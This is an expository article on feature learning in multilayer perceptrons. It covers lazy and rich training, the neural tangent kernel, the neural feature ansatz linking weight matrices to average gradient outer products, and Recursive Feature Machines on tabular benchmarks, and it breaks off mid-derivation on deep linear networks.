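# Feature learning in multilayer perceptrons and what it explains about large language models

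## Multilayer perceptrons, features and the question about language models

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a neural network that alternates matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function applied to each unit separately. The design developed from the perceptron of the mid-twentieth century, and theorists still favour it because it is simple enough to analyse. Gradient descent trains an MLP by repeatedly adjusting its weights in the direction that lowers the error. During training, the network's internal representation of its inputs may change to suit the task, which researchers call feature learning.

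Most large language models are transformers, and every layer of a transformer contains an MLP. Theoretical results about small MLPs might therefore help explain what language models do. Whether they do depends a good deal on what counts as an explanation.

### The network and its place in a transformer

The simplest MLP has a single hidden layer. Theorists usually call it a two-layer network, because it has two sets of weights. For an input vector $x$ it computes

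$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x).$$

The number $n$ of hidden units is the width. Each unit has a vector of input weights $w_i$ and an output weight $a_i$. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ is often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A hidden unit with ReLU therefore measures how far the input points along $w_i$, and outputs zero when the input points the other way. The values $\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$ are the hidden activations. A deeper MLP feeds them into another layer of the same kind.

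A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector for one token can take in something from the others. The MLP block then processes the vector at each position independently. Leaving out constant offsets, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) writes the block as

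$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=f(x K^{\top})\,V,$$

where $f$ is now the nonlinear function. This is the two-layer network again, with a vector for its output. The rows of $K$ play the part of the $w_i$, and each row of $V$ enters the output in proportion to how strongly its unit responds. The surroundings differ, though. A theorist's MLP receives fixed data and delivers the final answer, whereas an MLP block receives vectors that attention and earlier layers have already transformed, and those layers are changing during training as well.

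MLP blocks hold most of the weights in a transformer's layers. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives about $4d^2$ weights for attention in a layer of width $d$, and $2d\,d_{\text{ff}}$ for an MLP block with hidden width $d_{\text{ff}}$. The hidden width is typically $4d$, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), so the block has $8d^2$ of the layer's $12d^2$ weights, or two-thirds. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, matches this count exactly. The configuration printed in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) has 12 layers of width 768, an MLP width of 3,072 and 84,934,656 parameters, which is $12\times 12\times 768^2$. Of these parameters, 56.6 million are in MLP blocks.

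That count omits the tables that turn tokens and positions into vectors. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and room for 1,024 positions, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), so the tables add about 39 million parameters and lower the MLP share to about 46%. The share is higher in newer mixture-of-experts models, which keep many alternative MLPs in each layer and use only a few of them for each token. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model of this type from OpenAI, MLP weights account for 114.71 billion of 116.83 billion parameters, or 98%, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Only 5.13 billion parameters are active for each token, so the MLPs' share of storage overstates their share of computation.

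### What counts as a feature

Here, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. An image classifier might represent an edge at a certain angle, and a language model might represent that a passage is in French. In feature learning, training adapts the network's internal representation to the data and the task.

Researchers agree on less than this. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a position paper by fourteen theorists, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call the definition of feature learning much debated and identify one point that everyone accepts: the hidden activations on a given input have to change from their values at the start of training. This condition is weak, because activations could meet it by drifting at random, without adapting to anything.

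Beyond the minimum, "feature" has two meanings. Researchers who study trained language models usually mean a concept that a person could name, while theorists of training mean a geometric change in how the hidden layer arranges its inputs, which they can measure without knowing what it represents. Two groups can therefore both report "feature learning" but have measured different things. Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of features among their ten open problems. They also leave open whether features correspond to directions and whether each one matters for only a small fraction of inputs.

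### A network that learns no features

The contrast case is a kernel machine, a predictor that compares a new input with the training inputs through a fixed similarity function $K(x,x')$. Given training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ with targets $y_1,\dots,y_N$, kernel regression predicts

$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j\,K(x,x_j),\qquad c=(\mathbf{K}+\lambda I)^{-1}y,$$

where $\mathbf{K}$ is the table of similarities between training inputs and $\lambda$ is a small penalty on large coefficients. The targets determine the coefficients $c$. They have no effect on $K$. If the similarity function suits the task badly, the only remedy within the method is more data.

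A neural network behaves like a kernel machine when its weights stay close to where they began. Collect all the weights in a vector $\theta$, with starting value $\theta_0$, and keep only the first-order term of the Taylor expansion:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^{\top}(\theta-\theta_0).$$

This linearised network can still be a complicated function of $x$, but it is linear in the weights. Each input has become a fixed list of numbers, the gradient at the start, and training is ordinary linear regression on those lists. The similarity between two inputs is the inner product of their lists, a sum with one term for each weight $\theta_p$,

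$$K_{\text{NTK}}(x,x')=\sum_{p}\left.\frac{\partial f(x;\theta)}{\partial\theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x';\theta)}{\partial\theta_p}\right|_{\theta=\theta_0},$$

which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, named the neural tangent kernel. For the two-layer network above it works out as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sigma(w_i\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x')+a_i^2\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x')\;x\cdot x'\Big],$$

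with every weight at its random initial value. With ReLU, the second term is the plain overlap $x\cdot x'$ multiplied by a weighted count of the hidden units that are active on both inputs. Nothing in the expression refers to the task.

The approximation would be a curiosity if real training never came near it. Jacot and colleagues proved that, under a standard way of scaling the weights, it becomes exact as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide. The kernel then settles to a limit that depends only on the depth, the nonlinear function and the variance of the initial weights, and it stays there throughout training. For least-squares regression the prediction at time $t$ has a closed form,

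$$f_t=f^{*}+e^{-t\Pi}(f_0-f^{*}),$$

where $f^*$ is the target and $\Pi$ is an operator built from the kernel. The error decays exponentially, fastest along the kernel's largest principal components. This is a large gain for theory, since it replaces a highly non-convex optimisation problem with a convex one, and *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) credits it with a revival of research on kernel regression.

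In the same limit, training barely changes the network's internal representation. The change in each hidden unit's activation shrinks towards zero, but the many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output, so the network can still fit its data. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lecture notes* that in a related infinite-width theory, the neural network Gaussian process, the internal representations do not depend on the training targets at all. Two networks trained on the same images with different labels would therefore represent them identically.

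### Lazy and rich training

Infinite width is one route to this behaviour, but Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that the essential factor is the scale of the network's output. If the output is multiplied by a number $\alpha$, a small change in the weights moves it $\alpha$ times as far, so the weights need to travel only about $1/\alpha$ of the distance to fit the data. When $\alpha$ is large, they hardly leave their starting point, and the Taylor expansion remains accurate. The paper proves that, for a model whose initial output is zero, the weights move a distance of order $1/\alpha$ over a fixed training time, and the output stays within order $1/\alpha$ of the linearised model's. Training of this kind is in the lazy regime, while training that substantially changes the internal representation is in the rich regime.

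One experiment makes the difference visible. Simon and colleagues trained a student network to reproduce the outputs of a fixed teacher network with three hidden units. The student had 200 hidden units and the form

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x),\qquad n=200,$$

and the inputs were two-dimensional, so each unit's weight vector is an arrow on a flat page. With $\alpha=0.1$ the arrows grew considerably and swung round until they clustered along the teacher's directions. With $\alpha=30$ they barely moved, even though the loss fell.

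The experiment reproduces an earlier one by Chizat and colleagues, who used 20 student units and 15 training points and raised the variance of the initial weights instead of the multiplier. Both of their runs reached nearly zero training loss, so they could not have identified the regime from the training curve alone. Lazy training did worse on new data. With 100-dimensional inputs, 50 student units and 1,000 training points, the test loss rose with the size of the initial weights, then levelled off at exactly the linearised model's test loss.

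A teacher with three hidden units favours feature learning, since the right features exist and the student can represent them perfectly. Chizat and colleagues also found a large gap on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A widened version of the image network VGG-11 reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% in the lazy regime, and a widened ResNet reached 91.0% and 56.7%. These gaps exaggerate the benefit of learned features. The lazy networks scored only 61.0% and 55.0% on their own training images, which suggests that they were failing to fit the data, and the paper attributes this to a badly conditioned optimisation problem. Other methods with fixed features had reached 82.3% and 84.2%, and comparing against the better of those reduces the advantage from about thirty points to about six.

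*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino, 2025) gives a cleaner demonstration. The researchers gave MLPs two angles, each as its cosine and sine, and trained them to output yes when exactly one angle lay between 0 and 180 degrees, which is an exclusive-or (XOR). The sines alone determine the answer, so half of the input is irrelevant. The networks had 100 hidden units and started from either small initial weights (rich) or large ones (lazy). The researchers withheld a region of the input space for testing.

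Only the rich networks gave correct answers in the withheld region. The matrix $W^{\top}W$, computed from the first-layer weights, measures how strongly the layer amplifies each input and combination of inputs. In this matrix, the rich network had almost erased the cosines, while the lazy network kept all four inputs as nearly orthogonal random projections. Without the cosine, angles of 30 and 150 degrees are the same input because their sines are equal, so training on one also determines the answer for the other. A network that keeps the cosine still distinguishes the two angles, so what it learns about one need not apply to the other. The rich networks' hidden representations also occupied fewer dimensions, and rich networks again generalised better when the task was AND instead of XOR.

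This is good evidence that the regime matters, because the experimenters set it through the scale of the initial weights. It is weaker evidence that the representation affects generalisation, because the weight scale changed both together. Brandon and colleagues describe their work as mostly descriptive and leave direct manipulation of the representation to future research.

### Three grades of "the same phenomenon"

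None of these networks is a language model. The claim that a finding about MLPs also holds for language models comes in three strengths, and people often switch between them within the same argument.

The weakest claim is that the two systems show the same behaviour. Both might improve suddenly after a long plateau, for instance. Shared behaviour can establish little about how the systems learn, because the rich and lazy student networks fit the same training data equally well even though the rich student reorganised its weights and the lazy one left them almost untouched.

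A stronger claim is that the same quantitative relation between measured internal quantities holds in both systems. Measurements could contradict this claim, which makes it worth testing. But the relation could still have different causes in each system, and any weakness in the researchers' chosen measure would also weaken the claim. For example, Simon and colleagues note that large models appear to converge on similar internal representations, but that the extent of the convergence depends crucially on the similarity metric used.

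The strongest claim, that the same cause is at work, requires an intervention in which experimenters change the proposed cause, hold the rest of the system steady and find that the effect changes as predicted. Changing the output multiplier $\alpha$ makes the clusters in the student's weights appear or disappear, which meets this standard, but only for that student network. A causal claim about a transformer requires an intervention in a transformer. This is expensive but possible in principle, because experimenters can read and alter every weight and activation.

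Researchers give several competing accounts of what rich training does and how much of it carries over to language models. Under the neural feature ansatz, a trained layer amplifies each input direction according to its influence on the output. Other researchers hold that networks acquire features in stages, learning the strongest components of a task before the weaker ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who reverse-engineer trained networks, study language models directly because they think meaningful concepts are hard to describe compactly in mathematics. Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model on a narrower task, stays close to the linearised regime. If so, kernel theory would describe it without any feature learning. Theorists of very wide networks study how training should change with size. Their maximal update parameterization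 scales initial weights and learning rates with width, which keeps large networks in the rich regime. Some of these positions are compatible. A language model could learn features in the rich regime during its original training and then stay close to the linearised regime during fine-tuning, and a network that acquires features one at a time could still end up with weights that follow the ansatz.

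## The view that networks weight inputs by their influence on the output

In the experiment with two angles, the rich network almost erased the cosines, which the task did not need. Gradient descent has no explicit rule for discarding irrelevant inputs, so this must have been a by-product of lowering the error. According to *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022), such training leads each layer to amplify a direction in its input to the extent that the network's output responds to that direction, so directions with no influence fade away.

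Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Daniel Beaglehole, Parthe Pandit and Mikhail Belkin call this the Deep Neural Feature Ansatz. (An ansatz is a proposed form for an answer, to be checked afterward.) They published a later version of their paper in *Science* in 2024. They also turned the description into a method by applying the same weighting to a kernel machine, which has no feature learning of its own. If networks learn features by weighting inputs according to their influence, the kernel machine should then learn similar features.

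### Two matrices and the claim that connects them

The first matrix depends only on the weights. If a layer multiplies its input by $W$, its neural feature matrix (NFM) is $W^{\top}W$. For any direction $v$ of unit length,

$$v^{\top}W^{\top}W\,v=\lVert Wv\rVert^2,$$

so the NFM records how much the layer stretches each direction. It leaves out how the layer rotates the result and which hidden unit receives it. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that the layer amplifies most.

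The second matrix depends on the function that the network computes. At an input $x$, the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists how fast the output changes as each input coordinate changes. Multiplying the gradient by its own transpose gives a square matrix, and averaging over the $n$ training inputs gives the average gradient outer product (AGOP):

$$G=\frac1n\sum_{p=1}^{n}\nabla f(x_p)\,\nabla f(x_p)^{\top},\qquad v^{\top}G\,v=\frac1n\sum_{p=1}^{n}\big(v\cdot\nabla f(x_p)\big)^2 .$$

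The second expression is the average squared response of the output to a small change in the input along $v$. Any differentiable predictor has an AGOP, whether or not it is a neural network. Statisticians had already used a closely related matrix, the expected gradient outer product, to find which variables matter in a regression.

The ansatz says that the two matrices are proportional. It applies to each layer separately. Let $W_i$ be the weights of layer $i$, let $h_i(x)$ be the vector that enters the layer, and let $f_i$ be the rest of the network from that point onwards, treated as a function of $h_i$. Then, throughout training,

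$$W_i^{\top}W_i\;\propto\;\frac1n\sum_{p=1}^{n}\nabla f_i\big(h_i(x_p)\big)\,\nabla f_i\big(h_i(x_p)\big)^{\top}.$$

The directions are in the raw data for the first layer and in the previous layer's hidden activations for a deeper layer. If the network has several outputs, the matrix of all their derivatives replaces the single gradient.

Some agreement between the two sides is automatic. Write $f_i(h)=g(W_ih)$, where $g$ is everything after the multiplication. By the chain rule, $\nabla f_i(h)=W_i^{\top}\nabla g(W_ih)$, so the right-hand side becomes $W_i^{\top}C\,W_i$, where $C$ is the average outer product of the gradients of $g$. If $W_i$ maps a direction to zero, that direction contributes nothing to either side, whatever the task. Under the ansatz, $C$ also preserves the relative weights of the remaining directions, so the later layers respond about equally, on average, to every direction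 that layer $i$ passes on.

### A worked example

Suppose the function is $f(x)=3x_1+x_1x_2$, and the data have a third coordinate $x_3$ that $f$ ignores. All three coordinates are independent standard normal variables, with mean 0 and variance 1. The gradient is

$$\nabla f(x)=(3+x_2,\;x_1,\;0).$$

The first diagonal entry of the AGOP is the average of $(3+x_2)^2=9+6x_2+x_2^2$, which is $9+0+1=10$. The second is the average of $x_1^2$, which is 1. The only off-diagonal entry that could differ from zero is the average of $(3+x_2)x_1$, and this vanishes because $x_1$ has mean zero and is independent of $x_2$. With unlimited data, then,

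$$G=\begin{pmatrix}10&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the first layer satisfied the ansatz exactly, its weights for $x_3$ would all be zero, and its column of weights for $x_1$ would have $\sqrt{10}$ times the norm of its column for $x_2$.

Weighting the inputs in this way changes which of them are close together. Under a matrix $M$, the squared distance between $x$ and $z$ is $(x-z)^{\top}M(x-z)$, and with $M=G$ it becomes

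$$10\,(x_1-z_1)^2+(x_2-z_2)^2 .$$

The points $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,5)$ are at ordinary distances of 1, 1 and 5 from the origin. Under $G$, those distances are about 3.16, 1 and 0. The third point is now indistinguishable from the origin, so a predictor that relies on this distance can treat training examples that differ only in $x_3$ as repeated measurements at the same point.

The AGOP captures the directions in which a function varies, but not how it varies along them. The function $(\sqrt{10}\,x_1^2+x_2^2)/2$ has the gradient $(\sqrt{10}\,x_1,\,x_2,\,0)$ and exactly the same AGOP, although it has no interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Someone who knew only the matrix could tell which coordinates to keep but would still have to learn the function.

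### What the authors prove

The simplest proof covers a network in which only the first layer is trained, on a single example $(x,y)$. The network is $f(z)=g(Bz)$, where $B$ is the first layer's weight matrix and $g$ stands for all the later layers. Training starts from $B_0=0$ and minimises $\tfrac12(y-f(x))^2$.

1. With learning rate $\eta$, each step of gradient descent is
$$B_{t+1}=B_t+\eta\,\big(y-g(B_tx)\big)\,\nabla g(B_tx)\,x^{\top}.$$
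The update is always a column vector multiplied by $x^{\top}$.
2. Because $B_0=0$, the weights keep this form at every step: $B_t=a_tx^{\top}$ for some vector $a_t$. The vector starts at $a_0=0$ and grows by $\eta\,(y-g(B_tx))\,\nabla g(B_tx)$ at step $t$.
3. The NFM is therefore
$$B_t^{\top}B_t=x\,a_t^{\top}a_t\,x^{\top}=\lVert a_t\rVert^2\,xx^{\top}.$$
4. At any input $z$, the gradient is $\nabla f_t(z)=B_t^{\top}\nabla g(B_tz)=\big(a_t\cdot\nabla g(B_tz)\big)\,x$, and its outer product is
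$$\nabla f_t(z)\,\nabla f_t(z)^{\top}=\big(a_t\cdot\nabla g(B_tz)\big)^2\,xx^{\top}.$$

Both matrices are multiples of $xx^{\top}$, so they are proportional wherever the gradient is not zero.

The argument works because one example gives the weights only one direction in which to grow, so it cannot show that training strengthens the right directions when there are several. It does show why the starting point matters. If $B_0$ had been random, the NFM would have contained the leftover term $B_0^{\top}B_0$, which is unrelated to the data, and exact proportionality would have failed. Radhakrishnan and colleagues take this as support for the ansatz, because they read it as showing that the ansatz holds best when feature learning is strongest and is made less accurate by random weights that never adapted.

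With more than one example, the factor $\nabla g(B_tx_p)$ differs between examples after the first step, and $B_t$ no longer reduces to a single product. The paper's other results use different simplifications to avoid this difficulty.

| Network | What trains, and for how long | Other assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Any later layers, any number of examples | First layer only, one step | First-layer weights start at zero; $g(0)=0$ and $\nabla g(0)\neq0$ |
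| Two layers, no nonlinear function | First layer only, any number of steps | First-layer weights start at zero; random, independent output weights with mean square 1; infinite width |
| Two layers, no nonlinear function | Both layers, two steps | The same |
| ReLU, any depth | One layer at a time, with random later layers | Standard normal inputs; infinitely wide later layers; an average over random output weights; gradient independence |

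The one-step result in the top row resembles the one-example proof because the weights in both contain only one direction. After one step from zero, the weights are $B_1=\eta\,\nabla g(0)\sum_p y_px_p^{\top}$, so the direction is the sum of the inputs weighted by their targets.

Gradient independence, the last assumption in the bottom row, is the assumption that replacing each weight matrix with a fresh random copy when computing a gradient doesn't change the result. Theorists often use it, and earlier work proved it for fully connected ReLU networks. The theorem that relies on it covers deep, nonlinear networks and holds for any first-layer weights, trained or untrained. Because the later layers are random, they respond equally on average to every direction in their input, and the matrix $C$ from the chain rule becomes a multiple of the identity. This establishes the proportionality but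 doesn't explain how a trained first layer got its weights.

Ordinary training adjusts all the layers of a nonlinear MLP together, over many steps and many examples. None of the proofs covers this case, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

### Measurements on trained networks

The largest test used 121 classification tasks on tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns as in a spreadsheet. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 1,024 units on each task for 500 passes through the data. They computed the Pearson correlation between the entries of each layer's NFM and those of the corresponding AGOP. To reduce the influence of random initialization, they gave the first layer very small initial weights (standard deviation $10^{-4}$) and subtracted each layer's initial weights from its trained weights before computing the trained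 NFM.

The median correlation was above 0.85. The correlation between the trained NFM and the NFM at the start of training was consistently lower. The match is close, though a correlation of 0.85 accounts for only about 72% of the variance in the entries, and proportional matrices would have a correlation of 1.

The result held, but more weakly, under some changes to the setup. With 64 units per layer, standard initial weights and a different optimiser (Adam), median correlations stayed above 0.65 in every layer for four other nonlinear functions. The correlation rose when the researchers made networks narrower or started them from smaller weights. Both changes push a network from the lazy regime towards the rich one, so the ansatz fits best where other evidence indicates that networks learn features.

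Correlations were higher on image tasks, at least in the first layer. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities with labels such as "smiling" or "wearing a necktie". On five of these labels, the first-layer correlation ranged from 0.970 for neckties to 0.998 for smiling, while the correlation between the initial and trained first-layer matrices was below 0.001. The results were less consistent in deeper layers. For glasses, the correlation dropped to 0.69 in the third layer and recovered to 0.99 in the fifth. On photographs of house numbers, it fell from 0.95 in the first layer to 0.60 in the fifth.

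On the glasses task, the researchers compared two networks with two hidden layers. They froze the first layer of one and trained every layer of the other. Both fitted the training images equally well, but the fully trained network made far fewer errors on new faces. The diagonal of its NFM, which has one entry per pixel value, came to show the shape of a pair of glasses.

The preprint's claims concern fully connected networks. The abstract of the *Science* version, *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks*, also reports evidence that the AGOP captures the features of convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformer-based language models. Belkin was more cautious in UC San Diego's article about the paper, *How do neural networks learn?*, where he says that large language models selectively pay attention to what matters and that the mechanism explains "at least some" of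 how neural networks do this. A correlation between two matrices is evidence for a shared measured relation, the middle of the three grades of claim. Critics of the ansatz have concentrated on the separate question of whether influence on the output causes the weights to take their final form.

### Features that predict the label for the wrong reason

If networks amplify whatever most affects the output, they should also amplify shortcuts. A shortcut, or spurious feature, is a pattern that correlates with the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. Radhakrishnan and colleagues added one to 1,000 photographs of trucks and planes, each 96 pixels square, by putting a star in the upper left corner, gold for trucks and black for planes. The star occupied a patch of 7 by 8 pixels, about 0.6% of the image. After training, the diagonal of the first-layer NFM showed that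 the network was relying on the star alone.

In another task, each image placed an everyday object next to a handwritten digit, and either half was enough to identify the class. The network relied mainly on the digit. Researchers call this preference for the easier of two equally good cues simplicity bias. The correlation between the NFM and the AGOP was 0.85, so the pixels that the layer amplified were broadly the ones that would most change the output if altered.

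In the most striking case, the researchers trained a network to detect lipstick using 40,000 CelebA faces, without planting any features in the images. It reached 90.79% accuracy on new faces, and the diagonals of both matrices highlighted the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips in the test images with one person's lowered accuracy by 3.66 percentage points, whereas replacing the eye region that the AGOP highlighted lowered it by 27.22 points, to about 64%. Presumably, people who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up too, and the network learned to use it as a cue.

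The swap is an intervention on the input, and its result is strong evidence that this classifier used the eyes. It is a much weaker test of the ansatz. The AGOP measures sensitivity to small changes, so large changes in the region it highlights should hurt accuracy in any predictor, including one whose weights violated the ansatz. The matrix was still useful in practice, because someone looking only at the 90.79% would not have suspected a problem, while someone looking at the matrix could see that the classifier might be using the eyes.

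The same diagonal can guide pruning. For several CelebA tasks, the researchers kept the 2% of pixel values with the highest NFM entries, blanked out the rest and trained a new network. Accuracy consistently improved. This suggests that the highest entries marked the useful pixels, and that the original networks had not fully suppressed the useless ones.

### A kernel machine that learns features

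The Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) is a kernel machine whose similarity function adapts to the training targets through the AGOP. The original version uses a Laplace kernel, in which similarity decays exponentially with distance, and measures distance with an adjustable matrix $M$:

$$K_M(x,z)=\exp\!\big(-\gamma\,\lVert x-z\rVert_M\big),\qquad \lVert x-z\rVert_M^2=(x-z)^{\top}M(x-z).$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity decays. Training then goes as follows.

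1. Set $M$ to the identity matrix, so that every input direction counts equally.
2. Fit kernel regression to the training data with the similarity function $K_M$. This gives a predictor $f$.
3. Compute the gradient of $f$ at each training input, and replace $M$ with the AGOP of $f$.
4. Return to step 2 with the new $M$, and repeat for a small number of rounds.
5. Keep the predictor and the matrix from the round that did best on validation data.

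No step in the loop passes errors backwards through layers, as neural networks do to compute their weight updates. The loop also works with other differentiable predictors in step 2, as *DANCE* (2026) describes. Later versions raise the AGOP to a power, written as $s$ in *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026). The choice of power affects whether the ansatz holds.

On data from $f=3x_1+x_1x_2$, the first round would weight a difference in $x_3$ as heavily as one in $x_1$. If the first fit were reasonably good, its AGOP would be close to the matrix with 10, 1 and 0 on the diagonal, and the second round would give $x_3$ almost no weight. A better fit gives a more accurate AGOP, which helps the next fit.

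Rescaling the inputs by the target's true AGOP could greatly reduce the number of examples needed. If the target is a polynomial of degree $p$ that depends on only $r$ directions out of $d$, a fixed kernel needs at least on the order of $d^p$ examples to beat a constant guess of zero. Radhakrishnan and colleagues show that rescaling reduces this to order $r^p$. For a quadratic that depends on 2 directions out of 100, that means a handful of examples instead of thousands, ignoring constants. But the true AGOP isn't known in advance, so an RFM has to estimate it from an imperfect predictor, and a poor first estimate could cause later rounds to emphasize the wrong directions.

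Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, address that worry for a linear RFM trained on noisy data whose targets depend on a few directions. They prove that at every round the learned matrix stays close to the one that unlimited data would produce, with an error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $n$ examples, so four times as much data halves the error. The result covers linear predictors with evenly spread inputs, but the RFMs used in practice are nonlinear.

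### Do RFMs find what networks find?

If the ansatz captures how networks learn features, an RFM and an MLP trained on the same data should learn similar matrices. On 12 CelebA tasks, Radhakrishnan and colleagues found correlations of 0.995 to 0.999 between the leading eigenvector of the RFM's matrix and that of a trained network's first-layer NFM. The RFM also learned the shortcut in the lipstick task. Replacing the eyes lowered its accuracy by about 39 points, compared with about 6 for replacing the lips.

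This remarkable agreement between two very different learning procedures may be due in large part to the data. The researchers ran the RFM for a single iteration on these tasks, and in the algorithm as printed, the first matrix is the AGOP of an ordinary Laplace kernel machine. A predictor with no learned features was therefore already sensitive to almost the same leading direction as the network. Many methods might find a direction that separates the classes so clearly.

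Artificial tasks with a known answer are a more demanding test. In one, inputs had 30 coordinates, and the target was the product of the first two, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$. This is another form of the exclusive-or, so neither coordinate alone helps predict the target. With 1,000 training examples, the RFM and a network with one hidden layer both identified the two relevant coordinates and predicted far better than kernel machines with fixed similarity functions.

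The two methods gave different results on a second task, where the target depended on a single direction in 10 dimensions through a fourth-degree polynomial. The RFM closely recovered the correct matrix and far outperformed the network, which according to the paper would have needed changes to its training procedure. This result favors the RFM as an algorithm, but it casts some doubt on the idea that its mechanism, though taken from neural networks, does what ordinary MLP training does.

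### Results on tabular data, 2022 to 2026

Radhakrishnan and colleagues promoted the RFM mainly as a way to make predictions from tabular data. It averaged 85.37% accuracy on the same 121 classification tasks, compared with 81.96% for random forests and 79.37% for neural networks. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, had been the best of 179 methods in an earlier comparison. The RFMs took 40 minutes to run, while the neural networks took 5 hours.

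Most of the six-point lead over neural networks came from the fixed kernel rather than from feature learning. A plain Laplace kernel machine, which is an RFM that never updates $M$, averaged 83.76%, so the fixed kernel accounts for 4.4 points of the lead and the learned matrix for the other 1.6. The paper reports that the learned matrix helped more on larger datasets.

Results were closer on a second benchmark, where the main competing method was XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees. It adds small decision trees one after another to correct the remaining errors. RFMs were ahead on classification, with an average accuracy of 83.84% against XGBoost's 83.63%. On regression, where the target is a number, XGBoost came first, with an average $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.780 against 0.776 for RFMs, and a better average rank.

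In *xRFM* (2025), three of the original authors, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and Belkin, rebuilt the method with David Holzmüller. The new version addresses a weakness of using a single matrix $M$ for the whole dataset. Suppose three coordinates matter when $x_0$ is positive and three different ones matter when it is negative. A single matrix can only show that all seven coordinates, including $x_0$, are relevant. xRFM first fits a quick model to a sample of the data, takes the leading eigenvector of its AGOP and divides the data at the median along that direction. It keeps dividing until no group exceeds a maximum size, typically 60,000 examples, then trains a separate RFM on each group. It can also restrict the AGOP to its diagonal, which suits tables because each column usually has its own meaning.

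In its developers' tests on TALENT, a benchmark of 300 datasets, xRFM had the best average rank on the 100 regression tasks, 4.70 among about 30 methods, followed by TabPFN-v2 at 6.55 and CatBoost, another program for boosted trees, at 7.79. A Laplace kernel machine without feature learning averaged 12.3, so the learned matrix and the other refinements made a substantial difference on these tasks. xRFM was also significantly more accurate than the original RFM on them. On the 200 classification tasks, xRFM ranked third.

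The comparison with TabPFN-v2 was slightly uneven because the benchmark's code gave TabPFN-v2 at most 10,000 rows of each dataset, to avoid running out of memory, while xRFM could use them all. TabPFN-v2 is a tabular foundation model, a transformer already trained on a huge number of other tables. It takes the new table's training rows as input and predicts the missing values without changing its weights. On a different benchmark, TabArena-Lite, xRFM was among the top three methods for regression and competitive on classification. Beaglehole and colleagues checked whether the choice of datasets explained xRFM's stronger showing on TALENT and concluded that it did not. They suggest that TabArena's stronger baselines and different tuning procedure may have played a part.

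By 2026, tabular foundation models had moved well ahead of xRFM. *TabPFN-3* (2026) includes xRFM among its TabArena baselines and reports that the best version of TabPFN-3 beats every model outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 Elo points. Elo ratings are based on pairwise wins, and on the usual scale a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about three times in four. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that every method in TabArena's top ten is either a tabular foundation model or an automated system that tunes and combines many models, so xRFM, which is neither, is outside the top ten. The report names RealMLP, a carefully tuned MLP, as the strongest TabArena competitor that is not a foundation model, and reports that TabPFN-3.5 beats it on 96% of splits.

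These are developers' reports on their own products, but rival developers report similar rankings. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists 99 methods on TabArena and places its own foundation model only eleventh, although the model's rating is 676 points above that of a default random forest. *TabPFN-3.5* reports that tuned combinations of MLPs still rank first in parts of BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes harder conditions. They lead on very large tables and on tables where the test data come from a later period or a new group.

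The RFM's claim to state-of-the-art results is therefore limited to the benchmarks of 2022 and, for regression, to TALENT in 2025. Researchers now also use it for other purposes, such as steering language models and reproducing grokking, the late jump in test accuracy that some networks show. Its decline on tables has little bearing on the ansatz. Foundation models benefit from prior training on other tables, while an RFM starts from scratch, and a method can predict less accurately than its competitors and still correctly describe how an MLP arranges its first layer.

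## Whether the neural feature ansatz describes a cause

A high correlation between the NFM and the AGOP means that a trained layer amplifies roughly the directions to which the output responds, but it does not show how the layer came to do so. The weights might grow along those directions because they influence the output, as Radhakrishnan and his co-authors propose, or some other condition might determine the weights and produce the match as a by-product. Simon and colleagues class the ansatz as a simple empirical law and compare such laws with those of Kepler and Hooke. Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately long before Newton explained them, and the ansatz may likewise be an accurate description that still lacks an explanation.

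### Networks without nonlinear functions

In a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix after another, algebra alone can produce the match. With $L$ layers, the network is $f(x)=W_LW_{L-1}\cdots W_1x$. Its derivative is the same at every input, so the AGOP is

$$G=W_1^{\top}\cdots W_L^{\top}W_L\cdots W_1 .$$

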